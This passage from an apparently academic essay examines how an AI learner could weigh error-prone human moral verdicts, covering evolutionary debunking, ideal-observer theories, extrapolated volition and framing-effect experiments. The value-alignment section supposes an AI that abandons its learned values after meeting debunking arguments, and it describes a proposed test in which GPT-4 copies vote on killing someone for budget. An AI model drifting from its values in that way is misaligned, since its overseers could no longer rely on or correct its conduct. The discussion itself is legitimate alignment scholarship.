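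The table adds some of Yeo's other cases, all with a prior of 0.5.

| Effect of the origin story | Chance of the intuition if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story yet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| True positives less likely | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| False positives more likely | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Intuition unrelated to the truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
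| Intuition points the wrong way | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

The third row has the same rates as the quick-to-condemn judges in the first section.

Yeo concludes from the model that a debunking argument should lower your confidence only if you had been giving your intuition too much weight. Someone who had already assumed a false-positive rate of 0.6 would already have a confidence of 0.6 and would have nothing to revise. The argument should even raise your confidence if you had thought your true-positive rate was only 0.001 and then learned that it is 0.5.

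The model also implies that debunkers often claim too much. Some say that we should suspend judgment about morality, or that our moral beliefs are probably false, but the model supports only lowering our confidence, by an amount that depends on the case. In the school example, the hypothesis is still more likely true than false.

Yeo also compares two kinds of debunking argument. In a *sensitivity* argument, the debunker claims that we would have had the same intuition even if it were false, which raises the false-positive rate. In a *safety* argument, the debunker claims that we could easily have had a different intuition even though the truth was the same, which lowers the true-positive rate. Yeo proves that raising the false-positive rate reduces the hypothesis's probability more than lowering the true-positive rate by the same amount, as long as the intuition counts in the hypothesis's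 favour at all. In the table, raising the false-positive rate by 0.4 brings the probability down to 0.64, while lowering the true-positive rate by the same amount brings it down only to 0.83.

That result depends on measuring the changes in percentage points. The odds depend on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the false-positive rate lowers them exactly as much as halving the true-positive rate. In Yeo's example, the false-positive rate rises fivefold, while the true-positive rate falls by less than half.

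The model also implies that the same flaw should not be counted twice. If we know how reliable the immediate psychological cause of a judgment is, learning how evolution produced that cause should not change how much we trust the judgment. A learner that already discounts a judgment for favouritism towards the judge's own group should not discount it again because favouritism helped our ancestors survive.

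### Did evolution track moral truth?

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Natural selection would have favoured parents who thought this, whether or not it was true. Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" (2006) uses cases like this to argue against *moral realism*, here the view that moral facts exist and don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

In this dilemma, realists must say how natural selection is related to these facts. If they say there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had pushed our values towards the truth. If they say our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths, a simpler rival explanation is that parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants. That explanation works whatever the moral truth is. As Dale and Saad (2024) summarise the argument in *Evolutionary Debunking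 and Value Alignment*, Street infers that our values are very unlikely to track facts of this kind. She responds by giving up realism while keeping morality.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, adds that chance played a large part. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are much more violent. A leading explanation is that chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos lived across the Congo River, where there were no gorillas. If the location of a few thousand gorillas could make such a difference, our own moral instincts might easily have turned out differently. This is a safety argument in Yeo's sense. The evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns apes' behaviour, not anyone's moral beliefs.

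Realists have an answer that resembles the barometer example. David Enoch, for example, assumes that survival is generally good. Because evolution tends to produce beliefs that promote survival, he argues, it also tends to produce beliefs that agree with the moral facts. Philosophers call this a *third-factor* reply because a third factor, survival, connects the beliefs with the facts.

In Yeo's model, a third factor can make the origin story itself evidence for the hypothesis. Suppose learning that a belief helped our ancestors survive raises its prior probability from 0.5 to 0.6. With the rates from the school example, the final probability is 0.69 instead of 0.60. This recovers some, but not most, of the lost confidence. Yeo notes that Enoch and others admit the connection may be weak.

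Koon objects that the reply is circular, because the belief that survival is good comes from the same moral sense that the debunker questions. An astrologer who defended astrology by consulting the stars would make the same mistake. Realists can answer that everyone has to start from some assumption, but the choice of assumption affects the conclusions. A learner that starts by assuming that survival is good has some reason to trust verdicts about feeding children, but much less reason to trust verdicts about duties to distant strangers or animals, because those verdicts did less for our ancestors' survival.

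In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Michael Huemer defends the general principle that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it unless you have reason for doubt. We already rely on appearances when we trust our eyes, our memories or a step in a proof. Someone who rejected the principle would presumably do so because it seemed false to them, so they would be relying on an appearance too. Huemer thinks moral appearances deserve the same initial trust as other appearances.

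This principle puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, but it doesn't give the learner a likelihood. "Some justification" is compatible with any true-positive rate above the false-positive rate, whether the two are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. The principle also allows for reasons to doubt, and a good debunking argument would be one. Finally, it applies to how things seem to you, whereas the learner has only other people's reports of how things seem to them.

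### Do debunkers need moral premises of their own?

Suppose research showed that racial bias affects how much people blame defendants. We would stop trusting those judgments, but only because we accept that race has no bearing on how much blame someone deserves. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May, 2019) points out that a debunking argument needs a moral premise like this one, as well as evidence about where the judgments came from. But the premise is itself a moral judgment, and it has an origin too. If debunking it takes another moral premise, and so on, the debunker faces a regress.

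Kumar and May think a debunker's premise only has to be more plausible than the belief it is used against. The premise that race is irrelevant to blame easily meets this standard. Kumar and May are more sceptical of arguments against morality as a whole, because they think the influence that the debunker identifies is either not clearly distorting or not the main basis of moral beliefs.

Katia Vavova raises a related objection, which Koon discusses at length. To show that evolution led us away from the moral truth, we would have to know something about what that truth is, but a debunker who sets aside every moral belief has nothing to compare our judgments with.

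Koon replies that we can discover we are unreliable without knowing the right answers. Suppose Marcus has many beliefs about "morphic resonance fields", then learns that swindlers implanted them using a microchip in his brain. He should stop trusting these beliefs, even if he has no other information about such fields. Koon thinks the same would be true if we learned that aliens had implanted our moral instincts to make us obedient. We would only have to stop assuming that the aliens had happened to make us right, without having to assume that obedience is bad.

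The arithmetic supports Koon on this point. Suppose a learner has no idea whether its judges are good or bad, so it gives equal probability to their being right 90% of the time and wrong 90% of the time. One of them says that an act is wrong. The probability of hearing this is 0.5 whether or not the act is wrong, so the verdict is not evidence either way. A thousand more verdicts on the same question wouldn't help either, because judges who are usually wrong would agree with one another as often as judges who are usually right. The learner can make progress only if its designers give it some reason, before any verdicts arrive, to think that people are right more often than not.

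Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as good evidence, and some philosophers conclude from this that debunking arguments undermine themselves. Koon answers with another imaginary case. Eric learns that a drug has distorted his thinking about what he ought to do and what he ought to believe. He can't fully trust his reasoning about how to respond, but that is no reason to trust the moral conclusions he reached while drugged. He should suspend judgment about all of it.

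In *The Scope and Limits of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo (2020) also defends debunking against the regress objection but has doubts about the evidence for some of its broadest forms. We can't rerun human evolution under different conditions to see which moral intuitions would result. Experiments on present-day people provide better evidence, although they usually bear on narrower sets of judgments.

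### What would the hidden variable be?

Street's argument is against realism, but the hidden variable a learner tries to infer doesn't have to be a moral fact as realists understand it. Under other theories of what moral judgments are about, the learner would be inferring something different.

| View | What the hidden variable would be | What a mistaken verdict would be |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A fact that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes | One that doesn't match the fact |
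| Constructivism | The result of applying a certain procedure to people's moral attitudes | One that wouldn't survive the procedure |
| Expressivism | The attitude that the verdict expresses | An insincere or confused report of the attitude |
| Error theory | Nothing, because no act is ever wrong | Every verdict of "wrong" |

*Constructivism*, Street's own view, makes the link between verdicts and facts much easier to explain, because both start from people's attitudes. If evolution had given us different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette, where our attitudes settle what counts as polite, so nobody worries that evolution has misled us about table manners.

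People can still be mistaken on this view. In one of Dale and Saad's examples, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief after fully informed reflection. The learner therefore needs to know which procedure is the right one. Dale and Saad suggest that beliefs about this may themselves be open to debunking. (Ideal-observer theories, which the next section discusses, describe a perfect judge for the same purpose.)

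According to *expressivists*, people say "that's wrong" to express a feeling or give a kind of instruction. Harman remarks that expecting a moral judgment to explain observations would then be like expecting an explanation from "Alas!" or "Close the door!" On this view, a learner would be studying the judges' attitudes, much as de Font-Reaulx's learner studied Ben. Its job would be fairly easy, because honest verdicts are excellent evidence of attitudes.

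Some expressivists try to make sense of moral truth and error. They can say that slavery was wrong even where everyone approved of it, and in saying so they express their own opposition to slavery, including in societies that accepted it. On this view, the designers of an error model are partly expressing disapproval of certain ways of judging, such as judging while angry or from self-interest, so the model isn't a neutral description of how well people detect moral facts.

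*Error theorists* agree with realists that moral judgments are attempts to describe moral facts, but think there are none. Harman calls a view of this kind "extreme nihilism". It implies that slavery was not unjust, which is hard to accept, but as he says, people once found it hard to accept that the earth was round.

A designer who takes this view seriously should give it some probability. The figure of 0.97 in the promise case holds only if there is a fact to be right about. If the designer gives error theory a probability of 0.2 and the verdicts don't change that, the figure drops to 0.77. More verdicts may not lower the 0.2, because error theorists also expect people to make moral judgments, for the psychological reasons Harman describes.

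### Do moral judgments behave like beliefs?

Whether moral judgments are beliefs is partly a psychological question. In *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril tried to answer it by testing whether moral judgments follow one of the laws of probability.

The philosopher Michael Smith distinguished two ways in which moral judgments come in degrees. *Certitude* is how sure you are that an act is wrong, and *importance* is how wrong you think it is. You may be equally sure that lying to a friend for personal gain and killing an innocent person are wrong, but think the killing far worse. The Boltzmann model links the two, since it predicts that judges will make fewer mistakes about more serious wrongs.

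The experiment concerned *additivity*. Suppose someone is about to bring you either tea or coffee. If you are 70% sure it will be tea, you should be 30% sure it will be coffee. Desires don't work this way, because you might want both drinks very much. So if people's moral answers about two opposite options add up to about 100%, those answers resemble beliefs more than desires.

Participants answered on a slider from "not at all" to "very much", which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. In one dilemma, refugees from Africa want to enter the country. Some participants rated letting them in and others rated sending them back, so nobody could deliberately make the two scores add up to 100. The researchers then added the average scores for the two options and measured how far the total was from 100.

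The first study, with 389 people, found that beliefs came closer to adding up to 100 than desires did. In the second, which had 355 people and included moral judgments, the average distance from 100 was about 7 points for beliefs, 11 for moral judgments and 17 for desires. Moral judgments differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs. In a further analysis, the hypothesis that moral judgments resemble beliefs predicted the data about 9.6 times better than the hypothesis that they resemble desires.

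The third study, with 717 people, asked about beliefs, desires and moral judgments using the same 21 moral dilemmas. Desires were also closer to adding up than they had been in the earlier, non-moral dilemmas. People also tended to want the outcomes that others had rated as morally appropriate. Cohen and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that in moral matters people want what they believe is right.

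Another possible explanation is that the second study used different dilemmas for its questions about moral judgments than for those about beliefs and desires. Moral topics may produce answers that come closer to adding up, whatever kind of attitude the question is about. The wording of the moral question is also a problem, because it asked to what extent people deemed an action appropriate. They could have answered by saying how appropriate it was instead of how sure they were, which would mix importance with certitude.

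The results challenge expressivists, but they may have an answer. Some already treat certitude as a belief about how to classify an act in non-moral terms, which would explain why the scores add up. For the learner, the experiment is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people's moral answers are structured roughly like reports about something. But it can't show that the reports are accurate, because the scores can add up to 100% even when the beliefs are false.

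### Debunking and value alignment

Dale and Saad apply debunking arguments to the problem of value alignment, which is how to make artificial intelligence systems act on appropriate values. If the strongest of these arguments succeeded, the problem would be impossible to solve, because nobody could make even a reasonable guess at what the right values are. They think more limited arguments are more plausible and still matter. For instance, if we discount the interests of digital minds only because our ancestors gained nothing by cooperating with them, that may be a reason to stop.

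Designers can't avoid debunking arguments by aiming at human preferences instead of moral truth. People may want a system to take account of the best evidence about their values, including evidence about where those values came from. If so, a system that ignored debunking arguments would fail to do what people want.

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem either, because even a system that learned people's values perfectly might later come across a debunking argument and abandon them. Its designers could try to teach it which debunking arguments to accept, but experts disagree about this, so there are no agreed answers to train it on. Hiding the arguments would be difficult because their premises are scattered throughout the training data, and a capable system might take the secrecy as a sign that the arguments were good.

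Dale and Saad conclude that it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because a wrong change could make a safe system dangerous, while a right one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They want people to be able to correct the system later if it has been too cautious. This is sensible if the people correcting it can see the mistake, but in the previous section's slavery example, most of them would not have seen it.

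Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only if most or all of its members agree. As a first test, they suggest training three copies of the language model GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. They would then show the models made-up evidence that we believe early death is bad for evolutionary reasons unconnected with moral truth. Without being told that the person was imaginary, the models would vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would be enough to pass the test.

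The proposal assumes that an argument that misleads one member probably won't mislead the others. That is doubtful for three copies of the same model, which may share many weaknesses. The proposal also assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that this isn't true in combat or on a motorway.

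## Is moral truth what an ideal observer would judge?

Suppose an act is wrong just when a perfectly informed and impartial judge would condemn it. A mistaken verdict is one that this judge wouldn't give. A learner could look for mistakes by giving people more information, or by asking people with nothing to gain, and seeing how the answers change. These comparisons are a better basis for an error model than a guess about how reliable people are. But they deal with ignorance more easily than with partiality, because someone first has to decide whose interests an impartial judge would consider, which is a moral question.

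### Firth's ideal observer

The best-known theory of this kind comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). For Firth, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that on these theories the observer's disapproval makes an act wrong, rather than just detecting that it is wrong.

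Firth gave the observer six traits, and each suggests something different to a learner.

| Trait | What it means | What a learner would do |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-moral fact | Move an uninformed verdict towards the one the judge gives after learning the facts |
| Omnipercipient | Can vividly imagine everyone's experiences | Give more weight to people whose lives the judge finds hard to imagine |
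| Disinterested | Has no personal stake | Move the verdict away from the answer that benefits the judge |
| Dispassionate | Isn't angry with or attached to anyone in particular | Replace a heated verdict with a calm one |
| Consistent | Reacts in the same way to the same act | Ask again, and distrust answers that vary |
| Otherwise normal | Is like an ordinary person in every other way | Correct nothing else |

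The observer knows only *non-moral* facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were wrong. The observer is otherwise a normal person. If all normal people lean towards inaction, and still do when they are informed, calm and impartial, then on Firth's theory this leaning is part of the moral standard and the learner should not correct for it.

### Correcting one judge

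On an ideal-observer theory, the likelihood is the probability of a person's verdict given what an ideal observer would judge. The verdict and the ideal observer's judgment are both responses to a case, and psychologists can study how responses change with conditions.

Tom thinks it would be wrong of Ann to take the paid work. He doesn't know that the friend has told Ann about two extra helpers. He is also helping with the move, and will have more to carry if Ann stays away. Suppose his judgment depends on four considerations, with positive numbers counting towards "wrong".

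| Consideration | Weight |
|---|---|
| Ann made a promise | +2.0 |
| Ann needs the money | −1.0 |
| Tom would have more to carry | +0.5 |
| The friend has other helpers (once Tom knows) | −1.2 |

Tom starts with a total of 1.5 and says "wrong". Learning about the helpers alone lowers his total to 0.3, and getting out of the carrying alone lowers it to 1.0, so he still says "wrong" in either case. With both changes the total is −0.2, and he says "not wrong". A learner that tried one correction at a time and recorded only yes-or-no answers would miss his mistake.

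Designers can't do this for every judge, but they could do it for a sample and compare first answers with corrected ones, which serve as the answer key that signal detection theory requires. Suppose that judges in Tom's position first say "wrong" in 95% of the cases where their corrected answer is "wrong", and in 70% of the cases where it is "not wrong". When a new judge in this position says "wrong", the odds that the act is wrong rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. When the judge says "not wrong", the odds that it is not wrong rise by a factor of 0.30/0.05, or 6. So when people benefit from condemning an act, their condemnation is weak evidence that it is wrong, but their acquittal is fairly strong evidence that it is not.

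Corrected judgments are still a long way from an ideal observer's. Suppose Tom then learns that Ann has let this friend down twice before, which adds 0.6 and raises his total to 0.4, so his verdict is "wrong" again. If that were the last relevant fact, his first verdict would have been correct, even though it was ignorant and self-interested, and the two corrections would have led the learner away from the truth.

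### Rawls's more ordinary judges

The political philosopher John Rawls required much less than omniscience. In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), he described *competent judges*, who have normal intelligence and know the facts of the case and what we would expect an average intelligent person to know about the world. They are reasonable, which includes being open-minded and aware of their own prejudices, and they can sympathetically imagine the interests of the people involved.

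Even a competent judge sometimes judges badly, so Rawls added conditions on the judgment. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from giving it, must have looked into a real case and heard all sides fairly, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must tend to agree. The judge must also not be consciously applying a moral principle, because Rawls wanted to use the judgments to test principles. A learner that follows the agreement condition and keeps only the verdicts competent judges share can't then count their agreement as evidence.

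Rawls simplified this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, summarises Rawls's *considered judgments* as those made with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. A judge should be reasonably well informed, shouldn't be frightened or upset, and shouldn't stand to gain or lose. Rawls also set aside hesitant judgments. He then adjusted principles and judgments to fit each other, a method that a later section discusses.

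Under Rawls's conditions we would discard Tom's verdict, whereas under Firth's theory we would work out what it should have been. Discarding verdicts is simpler, but it can leave a worse set of verdicts. In a slaveholding society, a rule against personal stakes excludes the enslaved as well as the slaveholders, and the enslaved know most about what slavery is like.

The confidence rule can do similar damage. Suppose that 90 of 100 people approve of slavery, 80 of them confidently, and that only 3 of the 10 who condemn it are confident. Keeping only the confident verdicts raises approval from 90% to 96%. Knight makes a related point about someone with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality but has little confidence in it. Excluding hesitant judgments would remove the ones that might have led this person to a better view.

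Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, thinks that Rawls's filters all test for *stability under reflection*. We ignore a judgment made in fear unless the person stands by it after calming down. The same test applies when someone learns where a judgment came from. Lenman still cares about children after learning that mammals evolved to care for their young. But if he found out that a hypnotist had made him feel disgust at the word "often", he would drop his feeling that there was something wrong with a friend's cycling to work often.

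A learner could use this test by telling people where a judgment came from and asking them again. But a prejudice can survive a lot of reflection. Lenman discusses an objection from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who argue that reflection can lead to moral truth only if we have independent reason to trust the judgments we start with. Following Bernard Williams, he replies that these judgments only need to be *ours*, because moral inquiry is a search for rules we can agree to live by. This answers the objection by changing the aim of moral inquiry, so a learner that accepted the reply would be looking for a shared outlook and would have no independent moral fact to find.

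### Lewis and Smith on what we would value

*Dispositional theories* replace the ideal observer with improved versions of ourselves. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, Lewis proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He defines valuing something as wanting to want it, so a smoker can crave cigarettes without valuing them. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and accurately as possible.

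On this account, a learner should discount a judge's verdict about a situation the judge has never tried to picture, and move it towards what the judge says after picturing the situation. The learner has less reason to correct for Tom's stake, since he may be picturing the extra boxes accurately. It also has to decide who "we" are, and it shouldn't pool the answers of two groups that would value different things even after full acquaintance.

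In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that the right act is the one a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual circumstances. Full rationality means having no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and reasoning well from them. Smith specifies actual circumstances because an ideal person has different needs. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) give the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. This person has reason to look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know.

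The same distinction applies to Tom. He should count the extra helpers in Ann's favour because she knew about them. If Tom had found out about them but Ann had not, they would make the result less bad but would not excuse her for ignoring what she thought was her friend's need. A learner should therefore correct for the judge's ignorance while still taking into account what the agent knew.

### Would ideal observers agree?

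Two people could know everything about Ann and have no stake in the matter, yet give different weights to her promise and her rent. Firth's definition refers to what *any* ideal observer would say, so if such observers disagreed about Ann, neither "wrong" nor "not wrong" would be the correct answer. Smith expected all fully rational people to agree, and accepted that there would be no moral facts if they didn't. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* cites Thomas Carson, who says that if ideal observers agreed on only some issues, this would support a view somewhere between objectivism and relativism.

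A learner can allow for this by adding a third hypothesis, that ideal observers are evenly divided. Suppose that corrected judges condemn an act 90% of the time if it is wrong, 10% if it isn't, and 50% if ideal observers disagree. Ten corrected judges then split five to five. A learner with only the first two hypotheses remains at even odds and keeps collecting verdicts. With the third hypothesis, the learner can recognise that this split is about 165 times as likely if ideal observers disagree as it is under either alternative. It could still be wrong, because the judges might also split evenly if they all lacked some decisive fact.

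### Who decides what counts as ideal?

Ben-Moshe notes that we can't define ideal conditions as those that produce the right verdicts, because the definition would be circular. Firth and Rawls tried to avoid this by listing traits such as knowledge and calm, which seem to have no moral content.

Impartiality is harder to define in this way. Ben-Moshe's theory builds on Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*, an imagined third person with no connection to either side of a dispute. People develop this idea by seeing themselves as others do, then noticing that real onlookers are often misinformed or have something to gain. Ben-Moshe thinks the idea develops in two stages. The first spectator applies a society's own standards fairly. In a slaveholding society, it might be fair to "all concerned" while counting only free people. The second, universal spectator counts everyone the act affects.

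A learner that only removed personal stakes would stop at the first stage. Many people who owned no slaves assumed that the interests of the enslaved didn't matter, so in the imaginary society where 90% approve of slavery, most people with no stake in it might approve too. The universal spectator corrects this error. But Smith describes this spectator as "the representative of mankind", and the burning cat in Harman's example isn't human. Whether an impartial judge should count the cat's pain is a moral question, and we can't answer it from the meaning of "impartial" alone.

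The theory could still be useful. Most designers would gladly assume that every person counts, and that assumption alone would overturn many historical verdicts. But they would be putting a moral judgment into the likelihood, just as Kumar and May's debunker needs the moral premise that race is irrelevant to blame.

### Can one observer take in every life?

Critics of Firth also doubt that people can know what an omniscient observer would think. Kawall replies that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. We can learn the facts, talk to the people affected, and let others point out prejudices that we can't see in ourselves. We have no reason to think that an ideal observer's view of a white lie depends on the weather on a distant planet, though it conceivably could. Kawall concludes that in most situations we know enough, and have good enough characters, to predict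 the observer's reactions reliably. This shows that moral knowledge is possible on Firth's theory. For a learner, though, people's reliability is still in question, and many slaveholders would also have said that they knew enough and had good enough characters to predict those reactions.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati think that the ideal judge may be impossible even in theory. They were writing about *full-information* theories, which hold that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they fully understood every life open to them. Sobel argued in 1994 that we can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one can prevent us from experiencing another properly. One of his examples, which he recalls in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), was a first kiss. Someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a kiss would be like for someone who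 never has.

An ideal judge might live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel objected that remembering a life is very different from living it, and that the process might drive the judge mad. Rosati compared a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined insensitivity, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper. Someone able to appreciate both fully would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own from which to prefer one. Firth's observer faces an even harder task, because omnipercipience covers everyone's experiences, not just one person's possible lives.

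Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. Rosati's arguments also don't affect more modest theories, which ask what someone would want if they knew everything they were *capable* of knowing. In the comments on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any.

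Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that a definition of value has to give the right answer in every case, but a method for *learning* what someone values can be useful without being perfect. They suggest simulating versions of a person who have developed in different ways and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No version has to live every life, which avoids the problems with amnesia, but this also means that none can compare all the lives from experience, so the parliament may still misjudge some of them. This may not matter much for many everyday questions, including Ann's.

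### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch raises a more basic objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel discusses in detail. You have good reason to keep your watch charged because there is a correct time and the watch might get it wrong. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging it wouldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, Enoch argues that informing and calming a judge makes sense if there is an independent truth to find, but if people's responses create the truth, he sees no good reason to prefer their ideal responses to their actual ones. It isn't enough that idealizing makes a theory's answers more plausible, because a philosopher could adjust many theories to give more plausible answers.

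Sobel replies on behalf of theories about what is good for a person. Someone testing which ice cream they like best should clear their palate between flavours so that they taste each one as it really is. They can do this without believing that one flavour is independently the best. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing. The facts that idealization helps us get right are about what the options are like, not about their value. Enoch was unconvinced and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

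Sobel's reply gives a good reason to tell Tom about the helpers, but no reason to remove his stake, because Tom's wish to carry fewer boxes involves no mistake about the boxes. Adam Smith's account gives a better reason to remove it. People want to *deserve* praise as well as to receive it, so they already have a motive to imagine a fairer judge than their neighbours. Enoch's answer to this kind of appeal to ordinary practice is that we seek better conditions for judging because we assume there is an independent truth, even if that assumption is false. But he concedes that his objection fails against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

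Enoch's objection does not undermine a learner that corrects its judges, since an independent truth would give it an even better reason to do so. But the learner could no longer treat the ideal verdict as right by definition. Suppose that corrected verdicts match the independent truth only 90% of the time, and that first answers depend on the truth only through the corrected ones. An acquittal from a judge in Tom's position then favours "not wrong" by about 3.7 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Designers could measure how far first answers differ from corrected ones, but they could not use such an experiment to check the 90% figure.

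### Extrapolated volition and corrected surveys

In 2004, Yudkowsky based a proposal for artificial intelligence on a similar idea. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wished we were. The system would act on these wishes where they agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone might agree on not wanting to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

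Yudkowsky explains the attraction of ideal-advisor theories with an example from chess. Defining a good move as a wise one doesn't help a programmer, but defining it in terms of winning positions gives the program something to compute. Ideal-advisor theories seem to offer a similar procedure for values. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The system builds a model that predicts this person's choices, separates what they want from what they believe, replaces the false belief with the truth, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that the person would refuse the glass, so the system brings water.

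The difficult step is separating wants from beliefs. Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and moral views may be especially hard to separate in this way. Someone who says that enslaved people are happy could approve of slavery because of this factual mistake, or could be using it as an excuse that they would replace as soon as it was refuted. Correcting the belief in the model would change the verdict on slavery only in the first case.

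Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer make a more practical proposal in *Moral AI and How We Get There* (2024). They want to collect people's moral judgments, for instance about who should receive a kidney, and use them to estimate what people would say if they were better informed, less confused and more impartial. An AI system would then follow that estimate.

Ignorance is the easiest of the three to correct, because researchers can explain the medical facts and ask again. Confusion is harder to recognise. The participant in Cousins and colleagues' kidney study who ignored extra years of life for patients with dependents may have been confused, or may have thought that having dependents matters so much that the number of years no longer does. To correct for partiality, designers could ask respondents which influences on their judgments they reject. Many people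 who favoured patients of their own race would probably want the system to correct for it, but far fewer would have asked for this in a society that accepted slavery.

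## How much do irrelevant circumstances change moral judgments?

We can catch some moral errors without knowing what an ideal observer would say. If someone condemns an act under one description and accepts the same act under another, at least one answer is wrong. Psychologists have used this idea to test how much moral judgments depend on wording, question order, passing feelings of disgust, and the day of the test. In hard dilemmas, wording and order often change about a fifth of the answers and sometimes nearly half. Judgments about clear cases barely change, and disgust seems to have little effect. A learner can use these results to set the minimum error it should allow for, but the actual error may be larger.

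### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group read about the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. In the first group, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% in the second.

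*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. When different groups saw the two wordings, their answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average, which psychologists call a medium-sized effect. But journals prefer striking results, and many of the published effects were barely statistically significant. When McDonald and colleagues corrected for small studies with weak results that were probably missing, the average fell to 0.22.

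More than four fifths of these results came from the disease problem or a close variant, so they are weak evidence about moral judgment in general. The two programmes in the problem also save the same number of lives on average. Someone who thinks they are equally good can pick either without making a mistake, so the wording may affect only how people break a tie.

### Do philosophers do better?

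Other experiments change the order of the cases, often using the runaway-train cases described earlier, *Switch* (diverting the train) and *Push* (pushing a man into its path). Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that wording and order sometimes influenced people's answers to moral dilemmas, though not always by much.

We might expect professional philosophers to resist such influences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared 324 philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities (figures from *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments). In one pair of cases, someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer their own. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton 2014) lists the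 share of each group who rated the two cases as morally equal.

| Group | Snatching came first | Not offering came first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 44% | 33% | 11 points |
| Academics in other fields | 42% | 23% | 19 points |
| Philosophers | 38% | 25% | 13 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics | 38% | 17% | 21 points |

For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to think about other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long as the rest, but the order and wording of the cases affected their judgments just as much.

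Across both groups, 24% rated Push and Switch as morally equal when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. The order mainly affected ratings of Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch's average rating was 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Push's average rating changed only from 5.5 to 5.2.

In versions of the disease problem, 32% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the options described people being saved, and 79% did when they described people dying. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had a stable opinion about them, were no less affected by the wording.

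Many philosophers believe that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed this principle after seeing the side-effect cases first, but only 46% did after seeing them last. This result did not replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%. So there is good evidence that order changes philosophers' judgments about these cases, but much weaker evidence that it changes the principles they accept.

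A learner should vary the wording and the order from one judge to the next. If every philosopher had read about people dying, the learner would have seen 79% support for the risky programme and could have mistaken a shared effect of the wording for agreement about the facts. Giving each wording to half of them would have produced about 56% support, much closer to an even split.

### Disgust

Lenman's example of the hypnotist resembles two real experiments. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read a certain word, such as "often". Some then condemned Dan, a student who often picked discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. One wrote that "it just seems like he's up to something". The experiments had only 45 and 63 participants.

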